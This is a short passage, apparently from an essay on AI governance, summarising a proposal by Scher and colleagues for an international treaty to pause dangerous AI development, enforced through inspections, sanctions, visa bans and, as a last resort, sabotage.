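The treaty would also have to cover other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They propose pressuring holdouts with sanctions and visa bans and, if those fail, disrupting the dangerous project. Their treaty would ultimately depend on sabotage too, but inspectors and a published limit would make it much clearer when a government had exceeded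 that limit.
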